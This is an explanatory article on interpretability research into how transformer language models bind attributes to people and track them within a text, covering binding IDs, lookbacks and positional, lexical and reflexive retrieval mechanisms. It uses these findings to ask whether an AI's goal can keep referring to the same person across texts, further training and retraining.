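# Entity tracking and binding in neural networks as evidence on stable reference to individual people

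## Two kinds of internal pointer to a person, and what it means for one to last

Entity tracking is the ability to tell apart the people and things in a text and keep up with what is true of each. An *entity* is anything that a text or a model treats as one individual, here usually a person. An *attribute* is a property of an entity or a fact about it, such as the city where a person lives. *Binding* is the representation of which attribute belongs to which entity. Language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, track entities well enough to answer many questions about who lives where, and researchers have looked inside the networks to find out how.

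Their findings bear on a practical question. Suppose a developer wants an AI to care about a fixed list of people, such as the forty residents of a care home, and to keep caring about them whatever else it learns. Something inside the AI has to pick out each resident. The developer needs to know what that is, and whether it still picks out the same resident after the AI reads a new document, is trained further, or is replaced by a successor. Even if the goal never changed, the plan could fail because the link between the goal and one resident broke. (In the extreme case, called an "ontological crisis", a system's picture of the world changes so much that the terms of its goals no longer fit anything in it.) Most of the experiments test simpler things, such as whether a model can tell Alice's country from Bob's, so they only partly answer the developer's question.

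### How a transformer works through a text

Almost all the evidence comes from transformers, the dominant design for language models. A transformer splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. Each token position has a running vector, the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give the rule for one layer as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

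*h*<sub>ℓ</sub> = *h*<sub>ℓ−1</sub> + Attn<sub>ℓ</sub>(*h*<sub>ℓ−1</sub>) + MLP<sub>ℓ</sub>(*h*′<sub>ℓ</sub>)

Here *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and *h*′<sub>ℓ</sub> is the stream after that layer's attention output is added. Each update is an addition, so the vector at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have written. This lets an experimenter ask what a single component contributed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares the stream to a shared memory. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), each attention head works on a small part of that memory, and the parts may not overlap. One head can therefore write information in a particular place for a later head to read.

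*Attention heads* (the "Attn" term) move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from each position up to that point. The better the match, the more of that position's content the head copies. When a model reaches the question "Where does Bob live?", attention lets it use what it computed at the sentence about Bob. The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network inside each layer that works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a much longer one, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result again. The entries of the longer vector are the MLP's *neurons*. Many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so researchers also look for *directions*, which are particular mixtures of many numbers.

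Much of what follows depends on the difference between weights and activations. The *weights* are the numbers learned in training, and they stay the same from one text to the next. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes while reading a particular text, and they are gone when the run ends.

### Why a probe is not enough

Suppose a researcher feeds a model thousands of sentences like "Alice lives in France" and records the activations at each full stop. She then trains a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict from those activations alone which country the sentence named. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information, but the model's later layers may depend on something else. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, calls the disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the approach.

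*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three numbers and outputs their sum. It first computes three internal values: the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of all three, and the third number. The output weights multiply the first and last of these values by zero, so only the second affects the output. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the internal values are 5, 9 and 4. A probe on the first value recovers the sum of the first two numbers perfectly, but the network does not add in two steps, since changing the 5 to 500 leaves the output at 9.

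Trained networks show the same gap. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, altering the activations flipped the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, a probe could read the count with high accuracy from the activations at the objects' positions, but altering those activations no longer affected the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few parts, and ranked the parts separately by their weight in a probe and by their influence on the model's output. Removing the parts that ranked high on both lists flipped the output far more than removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe.

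A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. The standard check, due to Hewitt and Liang, is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's. A small difference suggests that the first probe did learn the task itself, but even a large difference doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe found.

To show that a model uses the information in its activations, a researcher has to intervene on them. In the most common design, she runs the model on "Alice lives in France" and again on "Alice lives in Peru", copies some activations from the second run into the first, and asks where Alice lives. If the answer changes from France to Peru, those activations carried the country in a form that the model uses. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, call this an interchange intervention and describe it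 as the standard tool of earlier work on binding. In another design, the researcher erases a direction that a probe has found and checks whether the model performs worse.

Neither is foolproof. As Barez and colleagues point out, a model may hold the same information in several places, so an erasure with no effect does not prove that the information was unused, and an imperfect erasure may damage something else. Even a successful swap shows only that the chosen activations matter; the model may also be able to reach the same answer in other ways. Still, an intervention that changes the answer in the predicted way is much better evidence for a pointer than a probe that reads a name.

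### Alice in the prompt, Obama in the weights

*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses short passages about invented residents, such as Alice, who lives in the capital city of France, and Bob, who lives in the capital city of Thailand. When asked where Bob lives, the model should answer Bangkok. It could not have learned this about Bob in training, and reading the passage does not change its weights, so the connection between Bob and Thailand must be in the activations. An *in-context pointer* is whatever picks out this Bob in those activations. Models attach abstract labels, called binding IDs, to the name and the country. Nothing about this Bob carries over to a new run, which can put a different Bob in Peru.

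If a prompt asks only for the name of Barack Obama's spouse, the model has no passage to consult, so if it answers "Michelle Obama" it must have got this from its weights. The structure through which it reaches what it learned about Obama in training is a *stored pointer*. Barez and colleagues review the evidence on where models store such facts, which points mainly to the MLP layers. One influential proposal likens these layers to a table of keys and values, in which a pattern such as a name retrieves associated information. They caution that a component with a strong effect on an answer may be only a small part of the mechanism, because large models tend to spread and duplicate information.

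The two kinds overlap more in practice than these two examples suggest. To answer "Bangkok", the model has to combine a link it has just read (Bob, Thailand) with a fact from training (the capital of Thailand). A stored pointer also operates through activations whenever the name comes up. But a stored pointer stays in the weights between runs, while the model has to rebuild an in-context pointer from the text each time. A famous person on the developer's list probably has a stored pointer already, but a care-home resident probably does not, so the developer would have to either describe her in every prompt or train the model on information about her.

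### The binding problem before language models

Psychologists faced the problem of keeping individuals apart long before anyone could look inside a language model. Different parts of the brain respond to colour, shape and position. *The Binding Problem* (Treisman, 1996) says that some mechanism has to tie together the information about each object and separate it from the information about others. Treisman's own theory was that attention does this. *The eye that binds* (Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt, 2019) summarises the theory as holding that an object's features stay unbound until a person attends to it, and can be swapped with those of another object. In one experiment, Treisman and her colleague Schmidt flashed coloured shapes and numbers for a fifth of a second, and some people reported a small green triangle where there had been a small green circle. A language model makes much the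 same kind of error when it puts Bob in Paris.

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* used the problem to argue against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with networks of simple units. In one of their examples, which von der Malsburg (2023) quotes at length in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism*, a network represents "John loves Mary" by switching on three units: John-as-agent, loves, and Mary-as-patient. Adding "Bill hates Sally" switches on three more. But the same six units would be on for "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", so the network's state doesn't determine who feels what about whom.

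Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) concluded that thought needs structured symbols. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents their case as a dilemma: either networks cannot recombine ideas as people do, or they do so by implementing a symbol system, in which case connectionism offers no rival theory of thought. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) still blamed poor binding for the failure of networks to generalise as people do.

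The results on Alice and Bob count against the simplest version of the complaint, because large models usually keep two such people apart and researchers can find part of the mechanism. The larger dispute continues. Von der Malsburg sees transformers as something like a synthesis of the two camps, while *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) holds that networks still lack human-like compositionality. The developer with the list can leave that dispute open, because a network might bind very well within a sentence and still lose its pointer to the person when its weights change.

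Pylyshyn himself offered a useful image for this second worry. In his theory of vision, also from the 1980s, the visual system keeps track of a few moving objects as if it had a finger on each. The finger doesn't describe the object, but it stays on it as its colour and place change, and the visual system can follow the finger to find out more. An AI would need something like this to keep caring about a particular person through every revision of its beliefs.

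### Three ways for a pointer to last

"The pointer survived" can mean three things. The pointer persists in *location* if the same neuron or direction still carries it. It persists in *function* if it still does the same job, such as retrieving facts about the person when her name appears. It persists in *referent* if it still picks out the same person.

These can easily occur separately. In a made-up model, neuron 12 switches on at the name of Anna Weber, a dentist in Bonn, which retrieves what the model has learned about her. Three altered versions of this model follow.

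- Neuron 12 still switches on at the name. But the new training texts were all about a singer called Anna Weber, and the later layers use the neuron only to get the capital letters right. Location has lasted and nothing else has.
- Neuron 12 now has to do with trams. Neuron 40 brings up facts at the name Anna Weber, and they are the singer's. The old job is still getting done, in another place and for another woman.
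- Neuron 40 responds to the dentist, whether the text gives her name or only mentions the dentist on the market square. Its effect, though, is to make the model decline to discuss a private individual. The person is the same; the place and the job are new.

These distinctions come up in real experiments. Barez and colleagues report that the direction for a feature can rotate during fine-tuning, and that one family of methods for comparing models cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. A pointer that is no longer at its old location may therefore still work somewhere else. If two models start from different random weights, "the same neuron" has no meaning until someone finds a way to match the parts of the two models.

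The developer's plan depends most on the pointer keeping the same referent, which is also the hardest kind of lasting to test. Checking only whether the model responds to "Anna Weber" gives the same result for the dentist and the singer, so a test has to use something that is true of one and false of the other. Even then, theories of reference differ on what makes an internal state about one particular woman. Function matters too, because a pointer that no longer influences anything can't protect anyone. Location matters mostly to an engineer who wants to find the pointer again and check it.

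How much a pointer has to withstand depends on the change. From the smallest to the largest, the changes are:

1. **A new text.** The weights stay the same and the model computes every activation afresh.
2. **Changed facts within a text.** Alice moves from France to Peru halfway through, and the model has to let go of France without letting go of Alice.
3. **Fine-tuning.** Developers train an existing model further, starting from its current weights.
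4. **Deliberate editing.** Someone alters the weights in order to change or remove what the model has learned about a person. This may touch fewer weights than fine-tuning does, but it is aimed at the stored pointer itself.
5. **Retraining.** Developers train a new model from new random weights. No neuron or direction carries over, so anything the two models have in common must come from the training data, the design and the training procedure.

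## Binding IDs: the labels that keep people apart within one text

A new text is the smallest of these changes, and even then no activations carry over. The only thing about an in-context pointer that could last from one text to the next is the way the model builds it. In 2023, Feng and Steinhardt worked out much of how models build these pointers, and most later work on binding starts from their account.

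### The task and the hypothesis

Their main task, CAPITALS, is the one with Alice in France and Bob in Thailand. Every name and country is a single token, and the prompt ends with "Bob lives in the city of", so the model's next token is its answer. Most of the experiments use LLaMA-30b, a Meta model with roughly 30 billion weights.

Feng and Steinhardt number the binding IDs *k* = 0, 1 and so on, in the order in which the pairs of a person and a country appear. Their hypothesis is that the model stores label 0 twice, at "Alice" together with the name and at "France" together with the country, and does the same with label 1 at "Bob" and "Thailand". When the question mentions Bob, the model finds the country whose label matches his. In its precise form, the hypothesis says that storing a label is simple addition:

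activation at a name = *f*<sub>E</sub>(*e*) + *b*<sub>E</sub>(*k*)

activation at a country = *f*<sub>A</sub>(*a*) + *b*<sub>A</sub>(*k*)

Here *e* is the entity (Alice), *a* is the attribute (France), and *f*<sub>E</sub> and *f*<sub>A</sub> are the vectors that represent them. The label consists of two vectors, *b*<sub>E</sub>(*k*) for the name and *b*<sub>A</sub>(*k*) for the country. The two can differ, as long as later layers match them to each other. Neither depends on *e* or *a*, so if Carol and Peru had come first, they would have had the same label vectors as Alice and France.

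A model could solve the task in other ways. It might write Bob's name into the activations at "Thailand", which would link the country to Bob without any label. Or it might store nothing extra and pick the first country after the name. Feng and Steinhardt derived two predictions that distinguish their hypothesis from these alternatives.

### Swapping and moving activations

The first prediction, which they call *factorizability*, is that the activations at a country's name contain the country and its label, and nothing else that affects the answer. To test it, they run the model on a second passage, in which, say, Carol lives in the capital of Peru and Dan in the capital of Japan. They then copy the activations at "Peru", from every layer, over those at "France" in the passage about Alice and Bob. Carol and Peru came first in their passage, so the copied activations contain label 0, which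 is also Alice's label. The model should now answer Lima when asked about Alice, and still answer Bangkok when asked about Bob. If the activations at "Peru" had contained Carol's name instead of a label, nothing would have connected them to Alice.

The model behaved as the label hypothesis predicts. It also did so when the experimenters copied a name instead of a country, and when they copied both. In that last case Carol and Peru have together replaced Alice and France, so a question about Carol gets Lima. A question about Alice, who is no longer anywhere in the activations, gets roughly equal probabilities for all the candidate cities. (One detail had to be found out by trial: the token right after a name also carries part of the name's label, so both tokens have to be copied.)

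The other prediction, *position independence*, is that once the labels are in place, it should no longer matter where in the passage the activations are. This would count against the idea that the model picks the nearest country. The prediction is easy to test in LLaMA-type models because each attention head rotates its queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, rather than reading the position from the residual stream. By changing the angle, an experimenter can make the activations at "Alice" appear to be where "Bob" is without changing their content. Feng and Steinhardt moved the two names past each other step by step until they had changed places, and then did the same with the countries. The model's answers hardly changed, whereas they would have switched if position had carried the binding.

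Moving a country later in the passage did make it a slightly more likely answer, whoever the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias towards recent text, since it is unrelated to which country belongs to whom. To correct for it when measuring accuracy, they subtract the typical scores of the first-mentioned and second-mentioned cities before comparing the two.

The position-independence experiment shows only that the model goes by Alice's label once she has one. The order of the sentences may well decide which label she gets, and later work suggests that it does.

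### Switching the labels and nothing else

Both tests move whole activations around, so a label always travels together with a name or a country. A stricter test would change the label alone. For this the experimenters need the label vectors, and they cannot read those off directly, because every activation is a sum of two unknown parts. The difference between two labels is easier to get. If the same country appears first in one passage and second in another, subtracting one activation from the other removes the country:

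Δ<sub>A</sub>(1) = [*f*<sub>A</sub>(*a*) + *b*<sub>A</sub>(1)] − [*f*<sub>A</sub>(*a*) + *b*<sub>A</sub>(0)] = *b*<sub>A</sub>(1) − *b*<sub>A</sub>(0)

In practice, Feng and Steinhardt average over 500 sampled passages instead of matching the countries one by one, so that the differences between individual countries cancel out. They obtain Δ<sub>E</sub>(1) for the names in the same way.

In the Alice and Bob example, the activation at "France" is *f*<sub>A</sub>(France) + *b*<sub>A</sub>(0). Adding Δ<sub>A</sub>(1) cancels *b*<sub>A</sub>(0) and leaves *f*<sub>A</sub>(France) + *b*<sub>A</sub>(1), which is France with Bob's label. Subtracting Δ<sub>A</sub>(1) at "Thailand" gives Thailand with Alice's label. When asked where Alice lives, the model uses her label, 0, to retrieve Thailand and should answer Bangkok, although the passage still puts her in France. If the experimenter also switches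 the labels at the two names, Alice and France both have label 1, and the answer should go back to Paris.

The table gives the labels in each condition, the answer the hypothesis predicts, and the accuracy Feng and Steinhardt measured. They counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the original passage, so a score near zero means the model almost always named the other person's city.

| Labels switched at | Alice | Bob | France | Thailand | Predicted city for Alice | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
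|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Paris | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Bangkok | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Bangkok | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Paris | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is the strongest evidence for the labels: two changes that each ruin the answers repair them when made together.

If the added vectors only damaged the activations, adding them a second time would lower the accuracy further. Random vectors of the same length also left the accuracy at 0.97 or above in every condition, so the effect depends on the specific directions of the added vectors.

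The model can reason with a switched label too. In a harder version of the task, it is also told that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on, and has to work out which colour Elizabeth likes. This means getting from Elizabeth to France, then to Paris, then to tan. LLaMA-65b, a larger model, managed this in 73–79 per cent of cases. Switching one side's labels cut this to 24–28 per cent, and switching both restored it to 71–77 per cent.

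### Two people called Carol

One of the paper's appendices tests passages about two people with the same name, such as Carol from Italy, who likes arts, and Carol from Japan, who likes hunting. Because the name doesn't distinguish them, the model has to bind each hobby to a country. It answered every question correctly. When the experimenters switched the labels on only the countries or only the hobbies, it gave each Carol the other's hobby every time. Switching both restored the correct answers.

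The part of the activation that represents the name, *f*<sub>E</sub>(Carol), is the same for every Carol, and the label is the same for whoever is mentioned first in a text, so neither identifies one particular Carol. Together they are enough to identify her within a single passage, which is all the task requires.

### The same labels in other tasks

If the labels are independent of what they label, labels from one task should work in another. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on CAPITALS passages with three people, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33. They removed the differences between the labels, which reduced the model to guessing, and then added label differences estimated on a different task. Differences estimated on CAPITALS itself restored accuracy to 0.88, the most one could expect from those estimated on another task.

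- PARALLEL lists both names before both countries ("Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of …"), so a person and her country no longer share a clause. Its labels gave 0.87.
- FRUITS is about what people like to eat. Its labels gave 0.80.
- SHAPES has no people in it. The model has to say which shape has which colour. Its labels gave 0.71.
- BIOS gives each person a one-sentence biography, from which the model has to infer an occupation. Its labels gave only 0.47.

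Adding no vectors gave 0.30, and adding random vectors gave 0.31. The result for BIOS is probably weak because the technique assumes that an attribute sits at one token, while a biography runs over many. The result for SHAPES is the most telling, since vectors that distinguish a green square from a blue circle also distinguish Alice from Bob fairly well.

The valid labels also seem to fill a continuous region rather than form a fixed list of separate symbols. Using the smaller LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt made new labels by mixing the differences they had measured, in varying and even negative amounts. Most of the mixtures worked. The model confused two people when their labels lay close together and answered well when the labels lay far apart. Random directions fall outside the region, which the paper calls the *binding subspace*.

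Every sufficiently large model tested in the LLaMA and Pythia families showed the mechanism, and the switches worked better in larger models. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) then used the binding subspace to try to decode whole statements from a model's activations, such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse) from a text about Greg, a nurse, and Laura, a physicist. A developer who wants to check which facts an AI has attached to which resident would find this more useful than a probe that detects "nurse" somewhere in the passage.

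### An exception: direct binding

Models don't always use labels. Feng and Steinhardt found that a model solved one task differently, a multiple-choice question with the options listed first. The prompt might list "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", then give a film review, and the model has to reply with the right letter. LLaMA-30b could not do this, so they used tulu-13b, which had further training in following instructions.

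Feng and Steinhardt ran it on two prompts that differed only in which letter went with which option. They then copied the activations at the end of each option, the tokens "ative" and the white space after it, from one prompt into the other. Both prompts have the same text at these tokens and list the options in the same order. If the label hypothesis were right, the copied activations would hold the same option and the same label as before, so the answer should not change. Instead, the copying changed the model's answer almost completely. The activations at the option must have contained the letter itself, which Feng and Steinhardt call *direct binding*.

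Direct binding is relevant to reference because one side of the pair carries the identity of the other. If a model bound people in this way, the activations at "Thailand" would represent Bob, or at least his name. But the evidence comes from one model on one unusual task, and the things bound are letters and sentiments rather than people.

### From labels to order

The 2023 paper numbers the labels but leaves open what the numbers stand for in the model. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, answer that they stand for order of mention. The passages in this study describe seven objects in seven boxes, starting with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and end with "Box Z contains the". The researchers recorded the activation at the box's letter in this last phrase and applied principal component analysis, which finds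 the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the activations were arranged along one direction according to each box's place in the list.

Changing an activation along this direction changed the answer. The intervention was

*x*\* = *x* + α*B*<sup>T</sup>(*Bx* + β*v*)

where *x* is the activation at "Z", *B* projects it onto the directions found, *v* is the size of one step, β is the number of steps and α sets the overall strength. With one step the model put the stone in Box Z, and with two steps the map. Steps three to six gave the map again, then the string, the watch and the meat, so the model skipped the coat, which was fourth in the list. Dai and colleagues explain the repeats and gaps by the fact that each place in the list takes up a stretch of the direction, and a step of fixed size can stay inside one stretch or jump over the next.

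Order of mention is different from position in the text. When the researchers put filler such as "I will find out that" before the passage, every box appeared later in the text but kept its place in the order. The values along the direction were almost uncorrelated with the length of the filler, which agrees with the position independence that Feng and Steinhardt found.

Dai and colleagues also rewrote the passages so that the objects and boxes were unrelated, with an apple mentioned in one place and Box E in another. The order of the objects still matched the order of the boxes along the direction nearly as well as before. This complicates the idea of binding, because the direction mostly encodes the order in which people or things appear, whether or not the text connects them. A model that relies on it will pair the second object with the second box, which is usually right in passages like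 the original ones. In a shorter 2025 version of the paper, Dai and colleagues tested boxes with several objects each, and recovering the order of the objects then took more than 20 directions instead of one.

These experiments change activations only at the question, so they can't show how the model assigns places while it reads the passage. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces more of the process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink. The model stores a character's place in the order at the drink's token and brings a copy of it to the end of the question. Attention then matches the two copies and retrieves the drink, which is a concrete version of "find the attribute with the same label".

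When a text gives several facts about each person, one number per fact is no longer enough. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used passages that give, for example, the birthplace and present home of Sean and then of Jose. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the activations at the city names formed a rough grid, with the order of the people along one axis and the order of the relations along the other. Jose's present home is in the cell for the second person and second relation. Pushing a city's activation out of its cell made the model less likely to give that city as the answer.

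The same study qualifies the idea of one binding subspace for all tasks. A projection fitted on one subject, such as cities, recovered the order less accurately from passages on some other subjects. It improved when the researchers shifted the activations by the average difference between the two subjects. The grid's layout seems to be much the same across subjects, while its position in activation space varies. This fits the imperfect transfer from SHAPES to CAPITALS and a method that measured only differences between labels. All of these passages are short or artificial, and order is less reliable in longer lists, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that models combine it with other mechanisms.

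### A seat number

A waiter who records orders by seat, such as "seat 2: fish", can serve the whole table correctly without knowing anyone's name. The next evening, "seat 2" refers to someone else. Binding IDs work the same way, as two experiments show quite directly.

In one experiment, Prakash and colleagues gave a model two stories and asked about Carla's drink in each. In the original story, Bob comes first and has beer, and Carla comes second and has coffee. In the second story, Carla comes first and has tea, and Bob comes second with a different drink. The researchers copied the activation at the end of the second prompt into the model's run on the original. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered tea, because by then it had already retrieved the drink from the second story. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered beer, which was not the right answer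 to either prompt. At those layers, the activation held a pointer to the first character's drink, which was Carla's tea in the second story but Bob's beer in the original.

The other comes from Li and Webb's *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026). They trained small networks from scratch on strings such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". They estimated the label vectors from half the names and used them to swap labels among the other half. The networks then gave the other person's attribute in 100 per cent of cases. They also compared "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" with "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice", which should both end in "friendly". Copying the output of the label-reading attention heads from the first string into the second pushed the answer towards "tall", so these heads carried the pair's position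 rather than Alice's identity.

Li and Webb's networks are far smaller than a commercial model and learned only this one task, but that allowed the researchers to vary the training data. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, switching the labels changed the answer in 23 per cent of cases. When each token served only as a person or only as an attribute during training, switching them changed the answer in 44 per cent. Networks apparently learn labels that don't depend on what they are attached to when the training data are too varied for shortcuts based on particular words. A plain network without attention learned such labels as well as a transformer did.

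A binding ID lasts in two of the three ways a pointer can. Its function persists because the label does the same job in each new text. Its location also largely persists, because the directions that carry it stay roughly where they were, apart from the shift between subjects. But its referent does not persist from one text to the next. Suppose Monday's report from the care home mentions Mrs Okafor first and Mr Lindqvist second, and Tuesday's report reverses the order. Mrs Okafor then has label 0 on Monday and label 1 on Tuesday, while Mr Lindqvist has label 1 on Monday and label 0 on Tuesday. A match between labels from different texts is therefore no evidence that the texts are about the same person.

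A binding ID refers to a particular person only within one text, much as "I" and "you" refer to different people on different occasions. Within Monday's report, label 0 picks out Mrs Okafor and nobody else. But it can't serve as the lasting link between a goal and a resident, for the same reason that "I" can't serve as anyone's name in a register. A goal tied to label 0 would protect Mrs Okafor on Monday and Mr Lindqvist on Tuesday. To reach Mrs Okafor in every report, the AI would have to start from something true of her in all of them, such as her name together with her date of birth, and use it each time to find her label.

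## How the labels behave when a text has many people

The passages in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments described two or three people. A report on a care home might describe forty, and a model that identified residents only by their place in the list could easily confuse the eighteenth with the nineteenth. Large models mostly avoid this because they also use names and other clues to find the right person. They keep information about one person at the tokens that describe the next, too, in a different code. Both findings suggest that one label per person is too simple an account.

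### Lookbacks

Prakash and colleagues, whose stories about Bob's beer and Carla's coffee came up earlier, call retrieval by order of mention a *lookback*. The model uses two copies of Carla's place in the order. The first copy, the *address*, is at the token "coffee", beside the *payload*, which is information the model may need later. When the question mentions Carla, the second copy, the *pointer*, reaches the end of the question. An attention head then matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload forward.

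To say what Carla's cup contains, the model needs two lookbacks in a row. In the first, the pointer holds the places of the character and the container, and the payload is the place of the drink ("second drink"). In the second lookback, "second drink" is the pointer, and the payload is the word "coffee". The activation copied in the earlier experiment came from between these two steps and held the drink's place but not yet the word, so the model answered "beer".

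To test the first lookback, Prakash and colleagues reversed the two sentences of a story, so that Carla and her coffee came first. They then copied the activations at "beer" and "coffee" from the reversed story over those at the same words in the original. This swapped the two words' addresses, so "beer" now had the address "second" and "coffee" had "first". The pointer for Carla was still "second", and the model answered that she had beer. The copying worked best at layers 33 to 38.

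Lookbacks make sense for a system that reads from left to right. The model processes the story before it reaches the question, so it stores each fact with an address instead of working out every possible answer in advance. When a story also says that Bob can see what Carla does, the model uses another lookback to add information about Carla to its representation of what Bob believes.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) supports the idea that models return to the source of a fact instead of carrying the fact forward. Its texts gave colours to two entities. At the tokens for one entity, a probe scored that entity's colours only 0.07 to 0.09 higher than the other's, and this advantage disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler.

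However, all of Prakash and colleagues' stories have two characters, and the question is always about the drink, the last item in a group. In their conference slides, *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger cite these among the limits that led them to try longer lists.

### Place, name and direct pointer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to find an answer in a text such as "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie".

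The *positional mechanism*, which is the lookback by order of mention, identifies the second clause as the one the question concerns and retrieves the answer from there. The *lexical mechanism* uses the word in the question, so when the question is what Ann loves, it finds the clause containing "Ann" and retrieves "pie".

The *reflexive mechanism* is named for its use of a pointer that comes from the answer and leads back to it. Attention only reaches backwards, so the activations at "pie" can hold a copy of "Ann", but those at "Ann" can't hold a copy of "pie", which comes later. If the question is "Who loves pie?", the model therefore can't search for a name with "pie" attached to it. Instead, it can place a pointer to "Ann" at the word "pie". When "pie" comes up again in the question, the model fetches this pointer, moves it to the end of the prompt and follows it back to "Ann".

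On an ordinary question all three mechanisms give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts like this one:

- **Original:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- **Counterfactual:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The experiment copied the activation at the last token of the counterfactual prompt into the model's run on the original prompt, at the last layer before the model retrieves an answer. The model's next output depends on which part of the copied activation it uses.

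| What the model follows | Clause it reaches in the original | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The position, "second clause" | Joe loves jam | jam |
| The name, "Ann" | Ann loves ale | ale |
| The direct pointer to "pie" | Pete loves pie | pie |
| Nothing in the copied activation | Tim loves tea | tea |

In the third row, "pie" is also the correct answer to the counterfactual prompt, so the copied activation might contain the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this by changing "pie" in the counterfactual to "cod", a word that isn't in the original. If the activation contained the answer, the model would say "cod", but a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to retrieve in the original. The model did not answer "cod". It did answer "cod" when they copied the activation one layer later, after retrieval, so the model can name things that are absent from the text.

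They also blocked attention from the word in the question to the passage in gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with about two billion weights. When the model depended on the direct pointer, blocking the pointer's route from the matching word in the passage cut accuracy to 6 per cent. When the model could use the name, blocking attention to the answer lowered accuracy only to 86 per cent. This fits the two definitions, since the name is already in the question but the pointer has to come from the passage.

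### Twenty clauses instead of two

In a list of 20 clauses, position almost fully determined gemma-2-2b-it's answer when it pointed to the first or last clause, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers when it pointed to the middle. Many of the answers that fitted none of the three mechanisms came from clauses close to the one that position pointed to. The model seems to use position to find roughly the right part of the list.

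The name and the direct pointer are more precise, since each picks out a single clause. The model relies more on the direct pointer when the answer to the question comes first in its clause, more on the name when it comes last, and on both when it is in the middle.

According to the slides by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, position became less reliable as the list grew and reliance on it fell, but accuracy stayed above 98 per cent. The number of clauses caused this change more than the length of the text did. When the researchers padded shorter lists with filler to match the length of the 20-clause list, the results were nearly the same as without the filler. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the name had less influence, and position became almost useless for the first half of the list, apart from the first clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why models often miss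 facts in the middle of long documents.

They then built a simple formula to predict the model's answers after an intervention. It gives each clause *i* a score:

*Y*<sub>i</sub> = *w*<sub>pos</sub> · 𝒩(*i* | *i*<sub>P</sub>, σ(*i*<sub>P</sub>)²) + *w*<sub>lex</sub>[*i*<sub>L</sub>] · **1**{*i* = *i*<sub>L</sub>} + *w*<sub>ref</sub>[*i*<sub>R</sub>] · **1**{*i* = *i*<sub>R</sub>}

Here *i*<sub>P</sub>, *i*<sub>L</sub> and *i*<sub>R</sub> are the clauses that position, name and direct pointer lead to. The first term is a bell curve centred on *i*<sub>P</sub>, and its width σ varies with the place in the list. The other terms each add a fixed amount to one clause and nothing to the rest. Suppose position leads to clause 6, the name to clause 10 and the pointer to clause 14. Clause 6 gets the peak of the bell curve, clauses 5 and 7 get slightly less, and clauses 10 and 14 each get their own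 fixed amount.

The researchers fitted the weights to the averaged answers of gemma-2-2b-it, using 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three clauses, and held out some combinations for testing. The formula matched the model's probabilities with an average score of 0.95, which the paper's abstract reports as "95% agreement". The score measures how similar two probability distributions are, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical, so it doesn't mean that 95% of the answers were the same. A formula that used only position, concentrated on one clause, scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for giving every clause the same probability.

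Removing only the position term lowered the score to about 0.67. Removing only the name term made almost no difference when the answer came first in its clause (0.94 instead of 0.95), but lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.75 when the answer came last.

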